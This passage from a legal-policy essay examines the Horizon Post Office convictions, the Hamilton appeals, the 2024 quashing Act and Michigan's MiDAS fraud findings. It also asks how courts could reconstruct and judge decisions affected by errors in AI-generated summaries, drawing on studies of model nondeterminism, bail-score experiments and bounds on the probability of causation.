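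English courts presume that software was working correctly. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that a defendant only has to show that it may not have been, and the side relying on the software must then prove that it was. But a defendant needs some evidence to raise that doubt, and Fujitsu and the Post Office had nearly all of it. Fujitsu kept logs of known errors, which the Post Office had a right to see. The judges who later heard the subpostmasters' appeals knew of no case before them in which the Post Office had disclosed those logs at the time.

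When Seema Misra's lawyers requested Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year. An official also classed an article about Horizon's problems as sensitive because it could help Misra blame the system, although she had supplied the article herself. A Post Office lawyer later hoped her conviction would dissuade others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

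Each conviction that the Post Office won without disclosing the logs also strengthened the presumption, because it became a reason to trust the program at the next trial. In 2012 the Post Office's board heard that the company had won every prosecution in which it had relied on Horizon's integrity.

### Hamilton: was the data essential?

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send old convictions back to the courts, referred 42 of these cases. The defendants had worked in branches as subpostmasters, managers or counter assistants, and were convicted between 2003 and 2013. English appeal judges must quash a conviction if they think it unsafe. The 42 argued that theirs were unsafe because the prosecutions had been an abuse of process, meaning that a judge who knew the facts would have stopped them. A judge can stop a prosecution if a fair trial is impossible, or if trying the person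 at all would offend the court's sense of justice.

In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered whether the defendants could have had fair trials by sorting the appeals according to whether the reliability of Horizon data had been essential to the prosecution. It called those where it had been "Horizon cases". In these cases, only Horizon's own figures showed that any money was missing. The Post Office accepted that 39 of the appeals were Horizon cases and that it had failed to investigate or disclose the program's faults. The judges agreed. If the data was unreliable, there was no basis for the prosecution, and the Post Office had withheld the material the defendants needed to challenge the data, so none of the 39 could have had a fair trial.

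Nobody had to prove that a bug had affected a particular branch on a particular day, which would often have been impossible by 2021. Josephine Hamilton, for example, had repeatedly called the helplines about her accounts, but the full record of her transactions no longer existed.

Many of the 39 had also pleaded guilty, which normally makes an appeal very hard to win. Hamilton admitted 14 counts of false accounting in 2007. The Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge if she repaid about £36,600, and made clear it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. The judges held that the guilty pleas did not bar the appeals, because every appeal was based on the Post Office's failures.

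This test resembles both the effect test and the same-result test but differs from each. Under a strict same-result test, some convictions for false accounting might have stood, since the defendants had entered false figures and a jury that knew about the bugs could still have convicted them. The Court of Appeal did not consider that possibility, because every prosecution had started from the claim that money was missing. It compared the real trial with a prosecution that a judge would have stopped, so it didn't have to predict a verdict.

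### The three appeals that failed

Wendy Cousins had pleaded guilty to 11 counts of theft involving benefit vouchers that customers cashed at her counter. The prosecution said she had claimed for vouchers that never existed and had put genuine ones through twice. Its evidence was a mismatch between the payments claimed and the pouches of vouchers that reached Girobank, and also signatures, date stamps and customers' accounts of their habits. A forensic accountant suggested a bug might have created phantom payments but accepted that this was speculation. The judges added that such a bug would have left her with too much cash in the till, and she had never described a surplus.

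Neelam Hussain, a branch manager, had transferred £83,000 on paper into a stock account she had invented. Horizon's records were a large part of the evidence, and a Fujitsu employee had stated that the system was working properly. Hussain's lawyer argued that this statement alone made hers a Horizon case. The judges disagreed because she now accepted that she had made the transfers, so the records were right on that point. She had also written an £85,000 cheque from the chequebook of a colleague's husband during the audit, and offered the colleague £5,000 to keep quiet.

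Stanley Fell's case was closer. As in many of the successful cases, Horizon showed a shortfall, in his case about £19,600 at his village branch. But within days he told a Post Office manager that he had been stupid to take the money, and later explained that he had used it to keep his shop going after signing a bad contract with a wholesaler. The judges held that Horizon was not essential to the case against him because he had explained the shortfall himself. His lawyer blamed Horizon for four earlier discrepancies that Fell had repaid, but they came to only £1,110.87.

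The weakness in this reasoning is that it relies on what a frightened defendant said. The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, a group of parliamentarians and academics who advise ministers, later found extensive evidence that subpostmasters had made false admissions and false guilty pleas because they feared something worse. Fell's admission was more specific than most, and he made it before anyone had charged him. Still, an admission gives little independent support to a program's figure if the person made it because they believed the figure must be right.

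In these rulings, the judges distinguished cases where a program only appeared in the evidence from cases that depended on it. The same distinction would be useful for AI. If a council used one faulty program to summarise 2,000 benefit claims, a refusal that rested on a bank statement the officer had read would stand, but one supported only by a sentence in the summary would not. To sort the refusals, the council would need to know what each officer had read.

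### The second ground: an affront to justice

The 39 had already won on the first ground, but they also asked for a ruling on the second, partly to be fully vindicated. The Post Office accepted this ground in only four cases, including Hamilton's, where it had improperly pressed people not to blame Horizon. It argued that carelessness is very different from wilful misconduct, and that it could reasonably have trusted Fujitsu's assurances in the early years.

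The judges rejected this for all 39. They held that the same misconduct can satisfy both grounds and that the Post Office had failed in the same way for over a decade. It had treated Horizon's figures as proof of a loss and left the accused to disprove the loss, although it knew that conviction could mean prison and ruin. It had also misled the courts, so judges had unknowingly sentenced people who had been denied a fair trial. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, had warned the Post Office that its main Fujitsu witness had known of at least two bugs and not mentioned them. Weeks later Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to destroy minutes of a call about Horizon's defects.

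This ground protects the courts' integrity, as the order in Hannah Payne's case did. But the Court of Appeal did not extend it to Cousins, Fell and Hussain, although the same organisation had prosecuted them in the same years. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, would cancel a decision over an "iota" of fake material, whatever its effect.

Both grounds depended on the Post Office's silence about faults it knew of or could have discovered. Hamilton therefore doesn't settle what should happen when an organisation relies in good faith on software whose faults nobody could have known about.

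### Why Parliament quashed the rest

Nearly three years after Hamilton, the courts had overturned only 103 of the estimated 983 convictions. In December 2023 the advisory board wrote to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, that case-by-case appeals were not working. Evennett lists the board's reasons. The Post Office had lost or destroyed evidence. Many subpostmasters distrusted the authorities too much to appeal, and court rules limited the Post Office's ability to concede. When the Post Office decided a retrial would not be in the public interest, the subpostmaster's conviction was overturned but she could not get full compensation. The board accepted that some of the 900 or so were guilty of something, but thought it "worth acquitting a few guilty people" to deliver justice to the rest.

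A television drama brought the scandal to a mass audience in January 2024, and Parliament passed a law that May. It quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland if they met a short list of conditions:

- the alleged offence took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018
- the person was running or working in a post office that used Horizon at the time, and the alleged offence was connected with that work
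- the Post Office, the Crown Prosecution Service or the police or prosecution service in Northern Ireland had brought the case

The conditions for quashing a conviction did not depend on whether Horizon evidence had been essential to the case, or had been used at all. According to the official notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024), officials were meant to be able to apply the conditions without any judgment or discretion, so that the government would not be interfering with judicial decisions. Scotland passed a similar law.

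Lawyers objected mainly that Parliament was doing the courts' work. Sir Robert Neill, who chaired the House of Commons Justice Committee, called it "most undesirable" to overturn convictions that courts had imposed in good faith, though he later accepted that the circumstances were exceptional. Lady Carr, the chief justice of England and Wales, said the courts could have coped with large numbers of appeals. She was probably right, but that did not answer the complaint that many people would never appeal. The government called the law unprecedented and said that it set no precedent, but ministers cannot bind a later Parliament.

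The law also cleared people whose convictions were sound. If three in 42 of the roughly 880 remaining convictions were like those of Cousins, Fell and Hussain, that would be about 60 people. This is only a rough guide, because the commission had selected the 42 and the law did not cover all of the 880.

The law's treatment of people who had already appealed is the hardest part to defend. It excluded any conviction that the Court of Appeal had upheld or had refused permission to appeal. So it cleared a subpostmaster who had done exactly what Fell admitted but had never appealed, and left Fell's conviction in place. Every witness before Neill's committee in April 2024 thought this unfair. The Lord Chancellor, Alex Chalk, had told a House of Lords committee in March that Parliament should not overrule judges who had specifically considered a case. That is a respectable constitutional reason,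 but the exclusion makes the outcome depend on whether someone had already appealed.

The law also excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, because the government considered that Horizon evidence had only corroborated those cases. This reasoning is close to the test in Hamilton, but ministers applied it to a whole class of prosecutions at once.

### MiDAS: re-reviewing every finding

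Michigan had to sort even more decisions, though with less at stake in each. In October 2013 its unemployment agency started using MiDAS, a program that also followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the reports didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if she did not reply in time or her answers did not satisfy its rules, it recorded that she had committed fraud. Many claimants never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to online accounts they no longer checked. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

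The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. After complaints and a federal lawsuit, its staff re-examined 62,784 findings by August 2017. They overturned about 85 percent of the 40,195 that the program had made alone, and about 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier batch of about 22,000 automatic findings. Since the agency was checking its own work, it may have upheld some findings that an outsider would have rejected.

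Michigan refunded about $21 million. Refunds did not compensate people for going bankrupt or losing a home in the meantime, so claimants also sued for damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim money from the state for breaches of due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. In Britain, subpostmasters could not use the redress schemes while their convictions stood, so quashing a conviction mattered partly because it opened the way to payment.

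### Individual inquiry, categories or a blanket rule

Individual inquiry is the most accurate of the three methods if the records survive and people come forward. It is also the only one that ordinary litigation offers. An English judge applying section 31(2A), for instance, must consider what would probably have happened to the individual claimant. As the Horizon cases show, this method fails because the people a faulty system has hurt most may be the least willing to return to court, and more evidence is lost with every year of delay.

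Sorting by category, as in Hamilton, saves most of that work because the fault needs proving only once. For each file, reviewers then only have to ask what else supported the decision. Michigan's figures suggest this sorting is sensible, since findings that rested entirely on the program were wrong about twice as often as the others. But the others were still wrong 44 percent of the time, so a human signature is limited evidence of independent support.

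A blanket rule makes most sense when nearly all of the decisions are bad or when nobody can tell the bad ones from the good. The harm of wrongly reversing a sound decision also matters, and it depends on whether the case can be decided again. Michigan could have cancelled all 40,195 automatic findings on the first day and let its staff reopen any that looked like real fraud. People who had committed fraud would have kept their money a little longer, and tens of thousands of innocent people would have avoided years of debt. Britain's law did not allow cases to be reopened in this way, so the guilty people it cleared will stay cleared. That was easier to accept because most of them had already served their sentences.

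An organisation that discovers a shared fault in an AI system could combine these methods. It could suspend every affected decision at once, restore those that other evidence clearly supports, and have a person decide the rest from scratch. The organisation that chose the software would then bear the burden of the delay. This approach would work badly for decisions that other people have already relied on, such as a custody order or a property sale, because suspending them would hurt someone who did nothing wrong.

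### Where reform of the presumption stands in 2026

The presumption that helped to convict the subpostmasters was still part of English law when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on changing it. The Ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI output, and not material that a device merely records. It also warned that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases, and noted that rape prosecutions often rely on digital evidence.

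In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, argued that AI and deepfakes make such safeguards even more necessary. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, hoping for a compromise. Her next version, published by Parallel Parliament, would have abolished the presumption and let court rules set out how to challenge computer evidence.

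By the March debate, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules and leave the presumption alone. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, welcomed the progress but said an "absurdity" would remain, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it. New rules could address this by making prosecutors hand over error logs. That would have helped Seema Misra more than any change to the burden of proof. There was no known report by early December 2026 that the presumption had changed.

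Meanwhile the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, software that some branches used before Horizon. The 2024 law does not cover Capture. Flinders (2026) reported in June, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. The defendant in the first appeal has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

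Restoring section 69 would not be enough for AI evidence. Academics from the Probable Futures project told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are outdated, because police and courts now use models that produce probabilities. Section 69 required proof that the computer was operating properly. Horizon would have failed that test if anyone had disclosed its bugs. But a face-matching program can run as its makers intended and still identify the wrong person.

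## Reconstructing the decision without the AI's error

In the Horizon appeals, the judges did not have to work out what a branch's accounts would have shown without the bugs. But a court whose test depends on the outcome of one particular decision has to form a view on what that decision would have been without the error.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' files. The summary for a woman with a heart condition includes a statement, unsupported by her file, that she went back to work as a cleaner in March. An officer reads the summary and refuses her claim. A reviewer can estimate what he would have done with an accurate summary by deleting whatever depends on the invented job and looking at what is left, giving the clean file to somebody else, running the program again, or comparing the refusal with decisions on similar claims.

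### Deleting the false part

Deleting the error is the easiest method because it needs only the written decision. It works well when a separate, compulsory ground for refusal remains, as with Sorwar Hossain's unpaid debt. Colombia's Constitutional Court did something similar when it found that the part of the Cartagena judge's ruling before ChatGPT's answers already contained a complete argument.

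The method is much less reliable when the officer weighed everything together. Suppose he also wrote that the claimant had exaggerated her chest pain. A reviewer would probably leave that sentence in because it doesn't mention the job. But the officer may have disbelieved her about the pain because he thought she was cleaning offices, in which case the reconstructed decision would still depend on the error. A dated draft or note from before he opened the summary would help a good deal, because it would show what he thought of her account at that point.

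Like Judge Horne's list of factors in Loomis, the reasons that survive deletion show only that a refusal would have been defensible.

### Giving the file to somebody else

A second officer who has seen neither the summary nor the refusal can decide the case again without an earlier decision to defend. For this, the agency needs the complete file as it stood on the day of the original decision, with the summary and everything based on it removed. But another officer might have decided differently even without the error, so a different result would not prove that the error changed the outcome.

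In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas. In each case, one of 21 magistrates chose between release on a personal bond and cash bail. The researchers matched cases that were similar in the court data, including the defendant's age and criminal history. The same magistrate gave similar cases the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55 percent of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases.

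So if a second magistrate grants what the first refused, the change of magistrate could easily be the reason. The matching was imperfect, since hearings bring out facts that are missing from the data. This probably lowers both figures, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them.

A decision can be hard to reconstruct even when the question is purely legal. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges had to choose which of two states' laws governed a car accident. Fifty-two percent of the judges' choices matched the answer that the experimenters had designed to be correct. Some of the judges were applying a flexible standard, so not every departure from that answer was a mistake.

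One fresh decider is therefore a sample of one, as is the new judge when a court sends a case back. If 19 out of 20 officers refused the woman's claim on the clean file, that would be good evidence for an agency that has to meet a same-result test. It would be little help with the effect test, because none of the twenty could report whether the invented job influenced the first officer. Few agencies would pay for twenty officers in a single case, though they might if the same fault had affected hundreds of cases.

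### Running the program again

If a program made or recommended the decision, a reviewer can correct the input and run the program again. This works well with software that follows fixed rules, such as Michigan's MiDAS, because the corrected income figure will produce the same answer every time. It works less well with language models, which can give different answers to the same input.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned each of 500 federal appeals decided two to one into a short question about which side should win. They asked each of three models every question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory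 answers and found no unsound analysis in them, only a different weighing of the arguments.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on at least some legal questions. Posner and Saran gave Klerman and Spamann's accident case to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both models followed the law in every run. But that case was designed to have a correct answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose questions because they had divided experienced judges. A disputed benefit claim may well resemble those questions, and perfect consistency on the accident case isn't evidence that a model would be consistent on them.

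A computer can answer the same question differently each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked one large model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the texts diverged from there.

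The company traced this to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different totals. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can determine which one comes next.

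When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer had this effect, all 1,000 texts matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the changed software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Someone who controls the machine can therefore do an exact rerun, but a customer of a hosted service usually doesn't have that control. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, quotes Anthropic's warning to its customers that even at temperature zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the chips also affect the answers, especially in models that reason at length before replying.

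Removing the error also changes the input, which can itself change the output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that when identical prompts were repeated to GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, about 24 percent of the outputs were distinct. The figure rose to 57 percent when the prompts were altered slightly. Changes of wording can also reverse a conclusion. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss. They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", and found that such slight changes could produce very different conclusions.

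A single rerun that comes out differently is weak evidence that the error was responsible. A reviewer would do better to run the program perhaps a hundred times with the error, a hundred times without it, and a hundred times with the error left in but a harmless sentence removed. If removing the harmless sentence changes the results as much as removing the error does, the error probably had no special effect on the outcome.

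In the claimant's case, the model made up the cleaning job, so there may be nothing in the input to remove. A new summary may leave the job out or contain a different invention. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), one model read the same set of tax judgments twice. It listed 78 legal issues the first time and 83 the second, with 63 in common, and the two runs fabricated different references. Even a good rerun can show only what the program would have written, not how the officer would have reacted to it.

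### Records, and the laws that require them

An exact rerun needs a long list of things:

- the version of the model, since a supplier may update or retire a model while keeping the product's name
- the whole prompt, including any standing instructions that the agency or supplier added out of the user's sight
- the documents that the system looked up before answering
- the settings, such as temperature, and ideally the hardware and batch size

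Few agencies will have all of this two years after a decision. They could much more easily keep the summary, a log of who opened it and when, and the drafts of the decision, all of which take up almost no space. These records would also address the difficulty faced by the Indian applicant in MZAPC, who lost because he could not prove what the tribunal had taken into account. A log would show that the officer had the summary open before he wrote the refusal, though it wouldn't prove that he relied on the cleaning job.

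The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. As adopted in 2024, it requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to build in automatic logging, and requires both suppliers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems intended for deciding who gets public benefits and for helping judges research and interpret facts and law.

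None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agency that installs its summariser in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore run it for more than three years without keeping a log.

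Even after 2030, claimants may not get what they need from the logs. Six months of retention is short compared with most litigation. The order in Hannah Payne's case was already about six months old when a Georgia justice asked about its citations. The 2024 text specifies what a log must contain only for some biometric systems, so an agency might record that somebody used the summariser at 10.14 but not what it produced. The classification also depends on what the maker intended the system for, so it may not cover a general chatbot that a clerk opens on her own account. The disclosure duties in Colombia's T-323 come closer to what a claimant needs, but they cover only judges.

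### How far people follow a program's advice

With good records, a reviewer can establish what the officer read. Measuring how much it influenced him requires experiments, and the best ones concern risk scores.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying. A program called the Public Safety Assessment calculated a recommendation from the defendant's age and criminal history in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement between judge and program by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions.

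The share of defendants who got cash bail was about 25 percent in both halves, but that total hides two shifts in opposite directions. Among defendants for whom the program recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it on 43 percent without seeing the recommendation and on 52 percent after seeing it. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 15 percent to 11 percent. An agency that defends its software by pointing to an unchanged overall refusal rate could be missing similar shifts.

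A larger trial in Utah also found a change in the total. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that, across 9,855 cases, judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6 percent when they had one. The judges decided from paper files, with no hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges had in front of them. This is about as close as anyone has come to a complete record of real judicial decisions, and a court reviewing a decision made after a live hearing will never have a record as good.

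Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider literature before the Utah paper came out and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance. In one laboratory study, participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice.

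These findings give some support to judges like Horne, who insisted that the score had changed nothing, but they are a poorer guide to invented facts. A judge knows that a risk score is an opinion and can disagree with it, but an officer who reads that a claimant went back to work in March has no obvious reason to disagree and will find the mistake only if he opens the file. The effort needed to correct a mistake also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

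It also matters whether the person reached a judgment before seeing the AI's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they saw an AI system's advice. Members of the public then switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0 percent of the time, and participants at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9 percent of the time. In two experiments on legal judgments, people who committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's wrong assessment stayed closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw the assessment first (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*). The Colombian court was therefore right to care whether the Cartagena judge had decided before he opened ChatGPT. An officer who starts with the summary, as most presumably would, is more vulnerable to its errors.

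### Seventy refusals in a hundred

None of these experiments can show what one officer would have done about one claim. Comparing similar cases gives a probability instead, and we can say quite exactly how much such a comparison can establish.

Suppose the summariser had a fault for a few weeks and inserted an invented job into 100 claim summaries. Officers refused 70 of those claims, but only 50 of 100 comparable claims with accurate summaries. How likely is it that the error caused the refusal of the woman's claim?

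The error caused at least 20 of the 70 refusals, or 29 percent. Each of the 100 claims belongs to one of four groups: those that officers would refuse either way, those they would refuse only with the error, those they would refuse only without it, and those they would approve either way. The first two groups add up to the 70 claims refused with the error, and the first and third add up to the 50 refused without it. The second group therefore has 20 more claims than the third, and it has exactly 20 only if the third is empty.

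If nobody belongs to the third group, the error was decisive in 20 refusals. The third group could be as large as 30, because officers approved 30 claims with the error in the summary, and the error would then have been decisive in 50 refusals. The probability that the error was decisive in the woman's case therefore lies between 20/70 and 50/70, or about 29 and 71 percent.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved this for the general case. They call the quantity the probability of necessity: the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain event, given that both did occur. If p is the refusal rate with the error and q the rate without it, then

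(p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

with zero as the lower limit if q is larger than p. Here the limits are (0.70 − 0.50)/0.70 and 0.50/0.70. No cleverer use of the same two rates could narrow the range without a further assumption.

If the error never helped anyone, the third group is empty and the answer is exactly 29 percent. An invented job can hardly strengthen a claim for disability benefit, but it could help by accident. An officer who finds the sentence odd may open the file to check it and notice a strong medical report that he would otherwise have missed. The third group will also contain people because officers are inconsistent. If every decision on these claims were like an independent draw, half of the 70 refused claimants would have succeeded without the error, which gives 50 percent. The Texas figures suggest that real decisions contain a fair amount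 of this kind of chance, so the true figure is probably above the 29 percent minimum.

The range also depends on conditions that may not hold:

- The fault must have struck claims regardless of their strength. If the model invents more when a file is long and muddled, and officers refuse muddled claims more often anyway, part of the 20-point gap has nothing to do with the error.
- The two rates must be accurate. With 100 claims in each group, chance alone could have produced a gap of 20 points when the true one was 7 or 33.
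- The woman must be a typical member of the group, with nothing else known about her claim that bears on the result.

The Dane County trial met the first condition because it used random assignment. For a defendant who got cash bail after the judge had seen a recommendation for it, the formula gives a probability between 16 and 100 percent that seeing the recommendation was decisive. Even a properly randomised trial in a real court can therefore leave the answer in an individual case almost entirely uncertain.

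### When the burden of proof decides

How a court would treat a range of 29 to 71 percent depends on its test. The following table also includes a weaker case, in which officers refused 66, rather than 50, of the 100 claims with accurate summaries, giving a range of 6 to 49 percent. "Wins" means that the claimant gets the refusal set aside.

| Test | Who must persuade the court | 70 refusals with the error, 50 without | 70 with, 66 without |
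|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman*, if this were a criminal conviction: the error did not contribute, beyond a reasonable doubt | The state | Wins | Probably wins |
| *Sanders*, read strictly: a different result was more likely than not | The claimant | Loses | Loses |
| The same question with the burden reversed | The agency | Wins | Loses |
| *LPDT*: a different result was realistically possible | The claimant | Wins | Unclear |
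| Section 31(2A) in England: the same result was highly likely | In practice, the public body | Probably wins | Wins |

In the stronger case, the claimant succeeds under Chapman and LPDT even at the bottom of the range, because a 29 percent chance of a different result is both a reasonable doubt and a realistic possibility. English courts ask whether the same result was highly likely, and few judges would say so even at the top of the range, where the chance is 71 percent.

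The burden of proof matters when the threshold falls inside the range. The second and third rows have the same figures and the same 50 percent threshold. Nobody can show whether the true figure is above or below that threshold, so the party with the burden of proof loses. This is a strict reading of Sanders, since Justice Breyer set no percentage.

In the weaker case, the chance of a different result is below 50 percent across the whole range, so it no longer matters who bears the burden of proving whether one was more likely than not. The burden now matters under the English test, because the chance of the same result is between 51 and 94 percent and the threshold for "highly likely" falls within that range. The claimant wins because the public body has to show that the same result was highly likely, and it can't.

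American courts have long used a rough version of this calculation in lawsuits over harmful exposures. According to Tian and Pearl, they have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk. Above that threshold, the probability that the exposure caused the harm is more than 50 percent, which guarantees "more likely than not". But the rule is hard on claimants. The error here raised the refusal rate by a factor of 1.4, so the woman would lose even though the probability that it caused her refusal may be as high as 71 percent.

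All of these figures concern whether the error was decisive. A claimant who can rely on an effect test or on Chenery hardly needs them if her letter gives the cleaning job as a reason. The comparison is more useful when the letters don't mention the job, because a claimant who can't show that her own officer noticed it can at least show that the officers as a group refused more claims when the invented job appeared.

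### Narrowing the range

A judge may be uneasy about deciding one person's claim from group rates, much as Eric Loomis objected to a sentence based on group data. The judge can address this by using a group that more closely resembles the claimant. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed that data on the characteristics of the cases give narrower limits on the probability of causation than the totals alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the idea to other kinds of knowledge, such as partial information about what causes what.

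Suppose that half of the claimants in each group of 100 had sent in a recent report from a heart specialist. The refusals might break down like this:

| | Refused with the error | Refused without it | Chance that the error was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 claimants with a specialist's report | 25 | 5 | 80–100% |
| 50 claimants without one | 45 | 45 | 0–11% |
| All 100 | 70 | 50 | 29–43% |

The totals are the same as before, but the individual claims are now much easier to judge. A woman with a specialist's report wins even on the strict reading of Sanders, because the error was decisive in at least four out of five refusals like hers. A woman without one loses, and would also lose under section 31(2A). Neither case depends on the burden of proof. But only the agency can draw up such a table, and only if it recorded which summaries contained the invented job and what else was in each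 file.
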